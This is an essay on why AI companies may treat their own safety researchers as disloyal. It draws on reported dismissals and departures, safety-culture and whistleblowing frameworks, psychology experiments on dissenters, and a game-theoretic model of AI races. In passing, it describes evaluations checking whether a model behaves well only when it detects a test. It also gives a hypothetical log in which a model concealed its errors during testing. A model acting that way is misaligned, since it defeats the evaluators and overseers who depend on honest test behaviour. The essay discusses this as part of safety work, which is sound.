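# Why AI companies may treat safety researchers as disloyal, and the effects on safety culture and staffing

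## Safety researchers in AI companies and the meanings of disloyalty

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also employ safety researchers to find, measure or reduce the dangers of those models. These researchers include scientists and people who write safety reports and policy. Their relations with their employers have broken down in public several times. In late 2020 a group left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded a competitor. In May 2024 both heads of OpenAI's team on the risks of future AI resigned. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz,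 2026).

Some managers at AI companies may see their safety researchers as traitors, but these events don't show that the companies do. The companies give other reasons for the events, and some open critics have kept their jobs. The word "traitor" also covers several kinds of conduct that deserve different responses.

### What the job involves

Much of the work is testing models before release. A company's staff assess what a model can do and what could go wrong, such as whether it would help a novice build a weapon or whether it behaves well only when it detects a test. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call such assessments early indicators of how a model may affect society, and warn that people may mistake them for assurances of safety. OpenAI gave part of this work to its Preparedness team, which it set up to track and reduce catastrophic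 risks from frontier models, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

Alignment research tries to make a model reliably do what its developers intend. OpenAI once had a "superalignment" team for this, led by Jan Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that the team's task was to understand the risks of powerful future systems and make sure people could control them. Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024 and listed the topics of his new job, which sounded almost the same as the old one. "Scalable oversight" means ways for people to supervise a model whose work is too long or difficult to check unaided. "Weak-to-strong generalization" concerns whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model to behave as the supervisor wants. "Automated alignment research"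 uses AI systems to do some of the research.

The results go into reports that executives weigh when they decide on a launch. A report may include a safety case, which is an argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. Even senior researchers may only advise on these decisions. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI and still found, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, that the top leadership made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and release.

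Some of these jobs also require sharing information with people outside the company. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, said that talking to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was part of the job. Another, Mikita Balesni, worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

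Many companies employ people whose job includes raising objections, such as compliance officers in banks and quality inspectors in factories. These people can usually point to a rule or a measurement. A safety researcher at an AI company often has to argue from a test result to a danger that nobody has yet seen, and even a correct argument may look like speculation to a colleague who has spent months preparing the launch. Successful safety research may also give the company a reason to postpone the launches it earns its money from.

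Many of these people also took the job because they were worried about the public. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its reputation on safety, according to the website The State of AI. Lazzaro suggested in 2024 that a company's safety record might be joining pay and computing power as a factor in the competition for talent. Lazzaro inferred this from a handful of departures, and one recruit's motives prove little about the rest. Still, a company that recruits people by appealing to a public mission gets employees who are committed first to the mission, and it should expect them to hold the company to it.

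### Safety culture

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The phrase spread without any agreement on what it meant. IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". A later IAEA wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), covers protection and safety in general, not just in nuclear plants. In an AI company, the term refers to the shared habits that determine whether people report dangers and whether the reports change decisions.

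The advisory group expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this, so it listed signs that an observer could check. They include a written statement from management that safety overrides production schedules if necessary, an independent internal unit in large organisations that scrutinises safety and reports to senior managers, and bonuses that do not depend on output alone. Another sign is that staff bring "a questioning attitude" to their tasks, and an assessor should ask whether managers and peers respect colleagues with a good attitude to safety. On this account, a workplace that treats staff as disloyal for asking questions has a poor safety culture, even if its written procedures look good.

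Under the 1991 text, managers should still discipline staff for repeated deficiency or gross negligence, but they should avoid punishing people in a way that teaches everyone else to hide mistakes. The group admitted that this balance is delicate, and it was describing the practice it wanted to see. Nuclear operators also work under regulators with long-established powers, while an AI company that wants the same habits has to rely much more on its own managers.

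### Objecting, leaving and reporting

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman named two basic responses of a dissatisfied member of a group, exit (leaving) and voice (staying and arguing for change). According to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a summary of Hirschman's book, exit can do some good by itself because a departure may signal to the group that something is wrong, while voice is often harder and more stressful. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that keeps a member inside and arguing when it would be easier to leave. In that sense, a researcher who objects to a launch and keeps working at the company is showing loyalty.

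Hirschman's scheme needs some care when applied to researchers in AI companies. *Hirschman and Voice* notes that Hirschman wrote largely about customers and members of organizations such as clubs, and did not use the idea to explain how employees behave inside firms. A researcher who changes companies takes along years of knowledge, while an unhappy customer who changes brands takes away only future purchases. An employer can also end an argument by dismissing the researcher, which a shop cannot do to a customer who complains.

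Whistleblowing goes further than ordinary voice. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined it in 1985 as the disclosure, by a current or former member of an organisation, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act on them, and scholars still use this definition most. The recipient can be inside the organisation. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* uses the term "internal reporting" for such cases, and describes a common sequence in which an organisation punishes or discourages internal reporting, the wrongdoing gets worse, and someone eventually goes to the press or a government agency. If that is right, a company that fears leaks has a selfish reason to treat its internal critics well.

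Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a concern. The punishment need not be dismissal. OSHA's *Know Your Rights*, a guide from the US agency for workplace safety, counts any action that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern, and gives exclusion from important meetings as a subtle example. To make out a legal case, an employee needs four things, according to OSHA:

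- protected activity, meaning something that a statute shields, such as reporting a hazard or refusing to do illegal work
- the employer's knowledge or suspicion of that activity
- an adverse action
- a connection between the activity and the action

Whistleblower laws mostly cover violations of law, so they may not protect an AI safety researcher who reports a danger that is legal. As Bommasani and colleagues observed in June 2025, a company might release a model without following its own safety policy and create an obvious risk without breaking any law. US labour law does protect employees who raise safety concerns together, but the example in the Labor Department's guide *Safety and Health* is about safety at work. A researcher's worry that a model will help a stranger make a pathogen does not easily fit that example.

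### Three things that "traitor" can mean

Someone who calls a safety researcher a traitor may mean that the researcher leaked information, left for a competitor, or opposed the company's goals from within. The following examples are invented.

Researchers may be accused of disloyalty for passing information out of the company. For example, a researcher might email an outside evaluator a log which shows that an unreleased model concealed its errors during a test, but which also reveals how the company trains the model. This can be a legitimate ground for discipline, because companies have an interest in protecting their trade secrets and some technical details would help a thief or an attacker as much as a rival. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, accept both concerns as interests that a reporting system has to manage. But whether the accusation is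 fair depends on what the log contained, whether the recipient already had a right to see such material, whether the researcher's job included sending it, and whether the law protects the disclosure.

A researcher who resigns and starts similar work at a competitor has not committed misconduct, though the first company may well be worse off and the old team may feel abandoned. If the researcher copied code or internal documents before leaving, the complaint would be about the copying, not the job change.

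**Opposing the company's goals from within.** A researcher might write to the executives in charge of a launch that the tests are incomplete and the model should not go out in March. Several colleagues add their names, but the company launches in March anyway, and the researcher writes again. The company cannot legitimately discipline the researcher for objecting, because it hired the researcher to raise such objections. It could legitimately discipline someone for falsifying a test result to force a delay or secretly damaging a training run. Continuing to object after a decision is more disputed. Managers can reasonably ask people to carry on with their work after losing an argument, and a colleague who reopens every settled decision takes up other people's time. But a second memo is appropriate, and necessary for a safety culture, if new evidence has come in since the decision.

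"Legitimate" has to mean more than "legal" in these judgements. American employers can generally dismiss someone over a disagreement without breaking any law, but a legal dismissal can still teach the remaining staff to keep quiet, which is the IAEA group's concern.

Some philosophers would say that the charge of disloyalty is mistaken. Ronald Duska argued in 1985 that employers have no right to demand loyalty from employees, according to EBSCO's survey of research on whistleblowing. If he is right, it is wrong to call a whistleblower a "traitor". Practical disputes would remain, though, because an employee who owes a company no loyalty may still have promised to keep its secrets.

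A company can also easily substitute one accusation of disloyalty for another. Suppose a researcher objects to a launch in June and sends a careless email to an evaluator in September. The company dismisses the researcher and cites the email. That may be the real reason or a pretext. The email alone wouldn't settle the question, but it would help to know whether other employees had sent similar emails and kept their jobs, who made the decision, and how soon after the objection they made it.

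### How a safety dispute created a competitor

Anthropic's founding explains why AI companies take the second accusation so seriously. In December 2020 OpenAI announced in its *Organizational update* that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years and planning a new project with a handful of colleagues. "We support their move," the company wrote, adding that the project would probably focus less on product development and more on research. In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and a small group of other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' interests with a wider mission.

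Safety was a large part of the quarrel, but not all of it. A timeline in The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* runs from differences over caution and growth in 2016, through a struggle over control of the language-model projects, to Amodei's sense that others were sidelining him. The people who left were not only safety researchers. Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, on which OpenAI's later business grew, so it is too simple to say that a product team drove out a safety team. The departures did show that people who objected to OpenAI's leadership on safety grounds could take their skills elsewhere and compete with the company.

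According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, by June 2026 Anthropic was OpenAI's closest competitor, and a funding round had valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI's last reported valuation. OpenAI's forecast of a project less concerned with products now looked mistaken. An OpenAI manager who hears a colleague object on safety grounds therefore has at least one precedent for wondering whether the colleague will leave to work for a competitor.

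### The language of trust

Companies seldom use the word "traitor", at least in public. The closest term in coverage of these moves came from a journalist, Lazzaro, who wrote that Leike was not the first leader to "defect" from OpenAI to Anthropic. Companies talk about trust. According to ABC News, OpenAI explained the October 2026 dismissals by citing a "breach of trust" and saying that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". The company also said that the researchers had violated policies on sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

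An investigator with the right documents could check whether a researcher breached an information policy, but a claim of lost trust is much harder to check. A manager may stop trusting a researcher because of a leak, but also because the researcher has friends at a rival or has written more memos than the manager wanted. The public phrase "lost trust" covers all of these cases, so it doesn't show whether a company regards a critic as disloyal.

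People who leave also talk about trust. Amodei told a Bloomberg interviewer in 2026 that disagreements over safety alone would not have made him leave OpenAI, since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He left because he did not trust OpenAI's leaders, and he saw no point in arguing with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, *Why argue with someone when you don't have*, 2026).

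## Why groups punish members who object

Suppose seven people have to sign a test report before a company can release a model. Six sign, and the seventh refuses because she thinks the tests were too short. Although she has accused nobody, her refusal implies that a competent person could look at the same evidence and conclude that signing was wrong.

If the six decide that she is right, they have to admit that they approved something they should have stopped. They might decide instead that she has misread the tests, which at least keeps the argument about the tests. Or they might decide that the problem is her character, and that she is self-righteous or was never really committed to the company. Blaming her lets them keep a good opinion of themselves without looking at the tests again.

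Social psychologists have tested parts of this sequence, though never in an AI company. Most participants were students or people doing small paid tasks online, and they usually judged a stranger. Such experiments can reveal a tendency, but they are weak evidence of how strong it is among colleagues who have worked together for years.

### The objection as a reproach

Someone else's good conduct can be unpleasant to watch because it invites comparison. Monin (2007) gives the example of a friend who spends her evenings volunteering at a soup kitchen. Someone who hears about it may compare opinions with her, and ask whether volunteering is the right thing to do. Or they may compare moral willpower, if they share her good intentions but don't act on them. The six signatories could make either comparison. Comparing willpower is probably worse for any of them who privately shared the doubts about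 the tests and signed anyway.

A group's reaction also depends on who hears the objection. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) distinguish whistleblowers, who typically report something clearly unethical to people who didn't know about it, from what they call moral objectors, who complain about something less blatant to people who are often complicit in it. Most internal arguments about AI safety look like moral objection, since the people who hear them often built the model or approved the tests.

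*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports the best-known experiments on this. In the version they used most, participants played detective and read about three burglary suspects, two white men and a Black man whose criminal record and missing alibi made him the obvious culprit. After naming a suspect, each participant saw a form supposedly filled in by an earlier participant, who had either also picked the Black suspect or refused to choose and called the task offensive.

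People who had just accused the Black suspect tended to like the person who refused to do so less than the person who went along. Observers who had not done the task first tended to prefer the refuser. According to *Do-gooder derogation* (2011), participants disliked the refuser because they expected the refuser not to like them.

The numbers are less impressive than the story. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review on a blog about research methods, goes through all four experiments:

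- In the first, people gave a speech against their own beliefs and then judged someone who had refused to. With 60 usable participants, speakers preferred the person who complied and observers preferred the refuser.
- The second introduced the detective task, with 49 participants. Those who had made an accusation rated the refuser lower, but a gap that size would appear about one time in ten by chance alone.
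- In the third, with 117 men, the accusers gave the compliant person an average of 1.63 and the refuser 0.53, a difference that chance would produce about one time in fifty.
- The fourth added a twist. Some participants first spent eight minutes writing about a value that mattered to them and made them feel good about themselves, and these people did not reject the refuser. That fits the idea that resentment protects a threatened self-image.

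The fourth experiment is also the one that other researchers have tried to repeat. The Open Science Collaboration, which reran experiments from 100 psychology papers, moved it online with 75 participants, according to *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017). The overall result was not statistically significant. Participants did rate the refuser lower than the compliant person, 0.27 against 0.98, but chance alone would produce a gap like that about one time in ten. Monin protested that nobody had consulted him and that a short online question had replaced the eight-minute essay. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second failure. It was one of the student projects collected in *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023), and about half of those projects succeeded.

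Replication Index argues that the original results sit suspiciously close to the usual threshold for significance, and that the Open Science Collaboration used too few people to settle the question. It suggests that about 100 participants might well have shown the effect. That seems a fair reading. The idea that people resent moral rebels is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to cite it as an established law when explaining a dismissal at an AI company.

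The AI case also differs because a safety objection is usually more debatable. Accusing a Black man because the task nudges you towards him is embarrassing once someone points it out, but the six signatories can honestly believe that the seventh is wrong about the tests. That belief might make her refusal sting less, but it might also give them a respectable reason for a dislike that has other causes.

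If any of these findings apply to companies, the most likely is probably that participants and observers judge objectors differently. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) likewise note in a review that the people who denigrate dissenters often took part in the questionable conduct. In a company, the launch team would then resent the objector while people outside the team thought well of her. Her reputation would depend on whom her manager asked, and the manager is likely to ask the people who worked with her.

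### Fairness against loyalty

Objectors feel some of the same pressure themselves. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, proposed that people who consider reporting wrongdoing must choose between being fair to everyone and loyal to their own group. They ran five studies, all with online workers.

First they asked 83 people whether they valued fairness or loyalty more, and how likely they would be to report each of seven offences. The offences ranged from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, and the offender could be a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative. People who put fairness first were somewhat more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). Willingness fell with closeness, from 5.32 on a seven-point scale for a stranger to 4.27 for a relative.

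A correlation can't show that the values cause the reporting, so the team tried to change people's values. They had 142 people write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. The justice group scored 4.98 on willingness to report and the loyalty group 4.47. A repeat with 151 people, which presented the essay and the questions as two unrelated studies, found a smaller gap, 4.67 against 4.30. In both studies, the essays changed answers about friends and relatives but made almost no difference for strangers.

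The other two studies came closer to real behavior. In one, 135 people recalled a time when they had or had not reported someone they knew. Those who had reported gave fairness as the stronger reason, while those who had kept quiet gave loyalty. In the other, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw sloppy work supposedly done by another worker. The fairness group was more willing to say that the worker had broken the rules and to recommend a ban, scoring 4.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.72 for the loyalty group.

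These effects are modest, and participants risked nothing by complaining about a stranger's typing. The studies also measure people's willingness to report problems, not how often groups retaliate, which is a question for the legal evidence. Still, they suggest that a leader who keeps telling a team to stick together may get fewer reports of problems without ever threatening anyone. The effect should be largest in small, close teams, which do a good deal of AI research.

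A later study by the same researchers looked at ordinary workplaces. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that, in a survey of 150 people from many professions, concern for others and loyalty were both related to whistleblowing. The respondents had expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to. A company that builds a reporting channel and then waits for reports may also be overestimating those factors.

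Waytz and colleagues concede that a person can be loyal to a friend, to an organisation or to society at large, and that a whistleblower may believe that reporting will help the organisation. In three studies with 929 participants, van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) found that thinking about a dilemma in more abstract terms made people more willing to blow the whistle when loyalty was on their minds. They argue that this is because the people who gain from a report usually form a larger and more distant group than the people it harms.

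When a safety researcher's objection stops a launch, it benefits the public, perhaps including people not yet born, but the people who lose the launch are the researcher's close colleagues. The researcher and a colleague can therefore agree on all the facts while the researcher sees the objection as an act of loyalty and the colleague feels let down.

### The black sheep effect

Groups often favour their own members. But in the 1980s José Marques and colleagues found that people judged a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider. They called this the black sheep effect.

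*Protecting the Ingroup* (Coull, Yzerbyt et al., 2001) describes the early experiments. In one, Belgians read about a likeable, neutral or unlikeable person who was either Belgian or North African. They judged the Belgian more extremely in both directions, and rated the unlikeable Belgian lowest of all. In another, law students judged good and bad speeches attributed to either a law student or a student of French. They rated the good speaker more favourably and the bad speaker more harshly when they thought the speaker was a law student.

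On the usual explanation, this harshness is a roundabout form of group pride. If the bad member is not really one of us, the rest of us still look good. Three further findings fit that account:

- The effect appeared only for traits that help to define the group.
- It was stronger, and in one study appeared only, among people who identified strongly with the group.
- People were also harsher when they expected to answer for their judgement to their own group than when they expected to answer to outsiders.

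Coull and colleagues gave 63 psychology students descriptions of four psychotherapists, three good and one bad, who interrupted patients and mixed up their records. While reading, the students heard a recording of facts about Andorra, and later they took a quiz on it. Students who identified most strongly as psychologists judged the bad therapist more severely, and their quiz results suggested that he had taken up more of their attention.

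More recent evidence is mixed. In *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*, Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015) put 52 students into groups of four for a competitive game in which one player behaved aggressively. The students rated an aggressive insider worse than an aggressive outsider, as the theory predicts, but they did not retaliate more against the insider. In *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026) ran two studies during the pandemic. People condemned members of their own group who broke the COVID-19 rules, but neither their identification with the group nor the level of threat made a detectable difference.

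The result from Rullo and colleagues deserves more attention than it gets, because nearly every experiment in this field measures disliking. Disliking someone is very different from firing them, which in a company involves managers, lawyers and the personnel department. We learn little about their role from experiments with students.

More basically, a safety researcher who objects may not be a black sheep at all. The bad therapist was bad by anyone's standards, but the researcher may be doing exactly what the company hired her to do. Her colleagues will see her as deviant only if they think the rule that matters is "don't hold up the launch" rather than "tell us what could go wrong", and a company can influence which rule its staff think matters.

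*Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a paper on Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, summarizes earlier findings on when groups reject a dissenting member. Rejection is most likely when the act looks selfish or unjustified, when the person seems beyond redemption and out of line with the group's values, or when the group feels insecure about its standing. Most of these conditions depend on how the group perceives the dissenter, and the group can easily misjudge her. Colleagues may think a researcher is building a reputation at their expense even when she is sincere and right about a model.

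Members may also find it harder than outsiders to regain a group's trust. *Exemplary Self-Discipline, Leniency towards Others* found in an experiment that people were more willing to rebuild broken trust with outsiders than with members of their own group. The authors attribute this to people expecting more of insiders and so feeling the breach more keenly. If the same holds at work, a company might forgive an outside evaluator for an indiscretion that would end an employee's career.

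### When insiders get a better hearing

So far this sounds bleak for internal critics. But there is a well-developed line of research that points the other way.

*It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) found that people are less defensive about criticism of their group when it comes from a member than when it comes from an outsider. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) reported three experiments on the reasons for it. By then Hornsey had seen the same reaction among Australians, Muslims and university students, according to the University of Queensland (2004). He explained that people suspect an outsider means harm but assume an insider wants the best for the group.

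The intergroup sensitivity effect looks better supported than the resentment of moral rebels. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, argue that most of the classic studies had too few participants to be reliable, but *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) reproduced the effect among African American, European American and Latin American students.

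However, people may dislike outside criticism because of a general rule of manners that only members should criticise a group, rather than because they are defending their own side. Thürmer and McCrea found that uninvolved bystanders also disapprove when one group criticises another. *Rules of engagement*, which reports three experiments on public statements about refugees, found that people rated even members of their own group less favourably for criticising a different one. Participants thought that people who criticised their own group were more constructive and knew more.

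Hornsey's results are consistent with Monin's because the comparisons differ. Hornsey compared a critic inside the group with a critic outside it, while Monin compared a person who refused with a person who went along. A safety researcher could easily get a better hearing than an outside evaluator who makes the same point, and still be less popular than the colleague who kept quiet. The targets also differ, because someone who criticises Australians in general accuses nobody in particular, whereas someone who criticises the test report accuses the six identifiable people who signed it.

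An insider's advantage over outside critics also depends on her colleagues believing that she means well. If Hornsey is right about motive, an insider should lose much of that advantage once she seems to have stopped caring about the company, for example because she mocks its products or is clearly about to leave.

Taking the complaint outside the company should have a similar effect. Colleagues may see a memo to the head of research as an attempt to help, but the same criticism in a newspaper embarrasses everyone who works there. They may reasonably ask what the researcher hoped to achieve. She may have a good reason, such as having sent three memos that got no reply, but most of her colleagues will never have seen them.

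A safety researcher who criticises a launch may seem less of an insider than a product engineer who does the same, even if she has never breached a confidence. Some safety researchers talk to outside evaluators as part of the job, and many have friends at AI safety organisations.

### Loyalty, voice and exit

Hirschman, who named exit and voice, also tried to explain which of the two a dissatisfied member will choose.

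When an organisation is getting worse, the members who care most about quality notice first, and they are often the first to leave if good alternatives exist. The organisation then loses the people who would have been its best critics. Loyalty delays their departure, and while they stay they look harder for ways to change the organisation.

But Hirschman thought a good critic should be able to leave, since managers can safely ignore someone who will stay whatever they do. His ideal critic could go but would much rather stay, which gives the objection more force. A safety researcher with a standing offer from another company fits this description rather well.

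The offer gives managers a reason to listen to her, but also a reason to wonder whether she has already chosen the other side. *How Groups React to Disloyalty in the Context of Intergroup Competition* (Travaglino, Abrams and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments on how people judge members who leave. The researchers sorted participants into invented groups, such as "inductive" and "deductive" thinkers, and let them watch a chat room where one member left during a puzzle. In the second experiment, with 75 usable participants, members who stayed scored 5.47 on a seven-point scale and members who left scored 3.64. Insiders who joined the competing group scored lower than insiders who only quit.

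This happened in groups that had existed for a few minutes and meant nothing to their members. The reaction may be stronger when people care about their group. In the experiments in *The Roles Of Ingroup Identification, Prior Commitment, And Group Needs*, participants who identified more with their group judged defectors more harshly. In the first of the chat-room experiments, with 45 students, participants also thought less of an outsider who had left the other group to join theirs. A researcher who changes companies on principle may therefore face reservations from new colleagues as well as old ones.

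Loyalty can also fail to produce criticism. Hirschman suggested that people who gave up a lot to join an organisation may at first refuse to see that it is deteriorating, though they may fight harder once they can no longer deny it. He also considered organisations whose output affects people even after they leave. An official who resigns over a war, for example, still lives in the country that is fighting it. Members of such organisations may stay for fear that things will get worse without them, and leaving becomes harder as things get worse.

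Hirschman had in mind American officials who doubted the Vietnam War and stayed in the government. Their colleagues tolerated them and gave them a recognised role as doubters. This made everyone more comfortable, but also made the doubters' opinions predictable and therefore easy to discount.

The parallel with AI is close. A researcher who believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic does not escape the catastrophe by resigning, so she may naturally think it is better to stay, and sometimes she will be right. But Hirschman's doubters suggest that tolerating critics does not prove a culture is healthy. A company can continue to employ open critics, as some AI companies have done, and still launch on the date it had planned.

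### Does a shared mission protect the critic?

The sense of mission that draws many people to safety work might make it easier to object. If everyone wants safe AI, a colleague who finds a danger has helped them all. Hornsey's finding that people are more generous to critics whose motives they trust gives this idea some support.

In the black sheep research, the harshest judges were often the group's strongest believers, and they were harsh about the traits that defined the group. This suggests that a company whose staff think of it as the careful one may react especially badly when a researcher writes a memo calling a launch reckless. She has questioned what distinguishes the company from its competitors, and perhaps the reason her colleagues give themselves for working there. A company that prided itself only on speed might find the same memo irritating but soon forget it.

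I would not put much weight on either prediction alone. The pandemic studies found no sign that identification mattered, and nobody has run the experiment inside a company with a mission. Both predictions can also be right at different times. Before a decision, an objection is advice on how to serve a shared purpose. Afterwards, it implies that the people who approved the decision betrayed that purpose, and those who believe in the purpose most have the most to lose by accepting the objection.

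Monin's experiments tentatively support this, since the participants who resented the refuser had already made their own choice. If timing does matter in this way, a company could try asking each of the seven to write down their doubts before anyone signs. This would be easy to do, and the objector would be answering a question at a point when nobody had a signature to defend.

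## How competition makes a safety objection look like help for a rival

When a safety objection delays a launch, the company loses money, and in a competitive market some of that money goes to its rivals. A manager can therefore resent the objection without having signed anything or feeling guilty.

### What a four-week delay costs

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a model. A safety researcher thinks the model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and that four more weeks of work would remove the danger. Waiting would cost the company $50 million a week, or $200 million in total. A disaster would cost the company $5 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $100 billion.

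For the company, a 1% chance of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of $50 million. Managers who look only at the company's accounts should launch, because waiting would cost $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. The researcher agrees with them on every number, but she counts everybody's losses, which come to an expected $1 billion, so she thinks waiting is well worth $200 million.

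With these costs, the company gains from waiting only if the chance of disaster is above 4%, while society gains if it is above 0.2%. If the chance is between those two figures, a researcher who does her job well will recommend waiting, which loses her employer money. In practice nobody knows the chance that precisely, and a manager who wants to launch can probably find reasons to estimate it at 0.1%, which is below both thresholds.

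Now suppose that the company's rivals wait for the same four weeks. The weekly cost of delay falls to $5 million because customers have nowhere better to go. The delay costs $20 million and saves an expected $50 million, so the company itself gains an expected $30 million, even though the model is no more dangerous than before. Some employees of AI companies have publicly called for a joint slowdown, which could change the calculation in this way, although each company would be tempted to launch while the others waited.

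Comparing the two versions also shows that competition accounts for $45 million of the loss each week, or $180 million over the four weeks. A sales director who complains that the researcher's memo would hand $180 million to competitors is about right about the effect, but he has no grounds for thinking that she intends it. Still, someone who secretly wanted to help a competitor would ask for the same delay, so the request alone can't reassure a manager who is already suspicious.

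In this example, a company would agree with the researcher and choose to wait if it gave other people's losses only about 16% of the weight it gave its own.

### A model of the race

It would be natural to conclude that the trouble comes from companies ignoring harm to others. But competition can produce dangerous choices even when every company would suffer fully from a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a mathematical model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. It has four variables:

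- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is its skill minus its level of safety (c − s), and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners on safety when µ is small.

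Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then chooses the same safety level s and has a 1/n chance of winning.

Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and a team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The team therefore gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

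s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is greater than 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e).

The paper has further formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
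|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know something about capability than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. But with enmity at 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability run less risk than teams that know only their own.

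This gives companies a respectable reason to keep their progress secret. A researcher who tells an outsider what an unreleased model can do might make a rival speed up. The argument doesn't apply to news that a model failed a safety test, though many test results also reveal capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder efforts to build trust, which they recommend to reduce enmity.

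The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. The authors acknowledge that they gave every team the same enmity and left out partial or uncertain knowledge of rivals. The model also covers a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release one AI model after another and can respond to their rivals. Cutting safety always speeds a team up in the model, but a commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all.

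A more serious limitation is that each team acts as one person. Nobody in the model can object, so it can't predict how a company will treat someone who does. It does show that a person who asks for a higher s is asking the company to accept a lower chance of winning, and that this will seem a bigger sacrifice the more her colleagues dislike their competitors. Leaders have some control over that dislike, since an executive who keeps telling staff that a rival would be a disaster for the world is raising e.

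### The argument for staying ahead

Some executives do think that a rival's victory would be a disaster. They argue that powerful AI is coming whether or not their company builds it, and that some of the other developers are careless. In their view, a careful company should stay in the lead because the leader can influence industry standards, advise governments and develop defences before anyone else has the means to attack. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026, described the company as locked in a race.

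Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of this reasoning. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a publication on AI governance, Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model in April 2026 but judged its hacking abilities too advanced for a general release. It instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare before less responsible developers had a similar model. Anthropic could do this only because it had built such a model early.

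The argument that the company's lead protects the world also makes an internal objection much more threatening, because it implies that anybody who reduces the lead endangers the world. A launch manager who resists a four-week delay can then say he is defending safety as well as revenue. Otherwise he would be defending revenue against safety, which is an awkward position at a company with a public mission. The researcher who wanted to prevent a disaster finds her colleagues accusing her, perhaps sincerely, of making one more likely.

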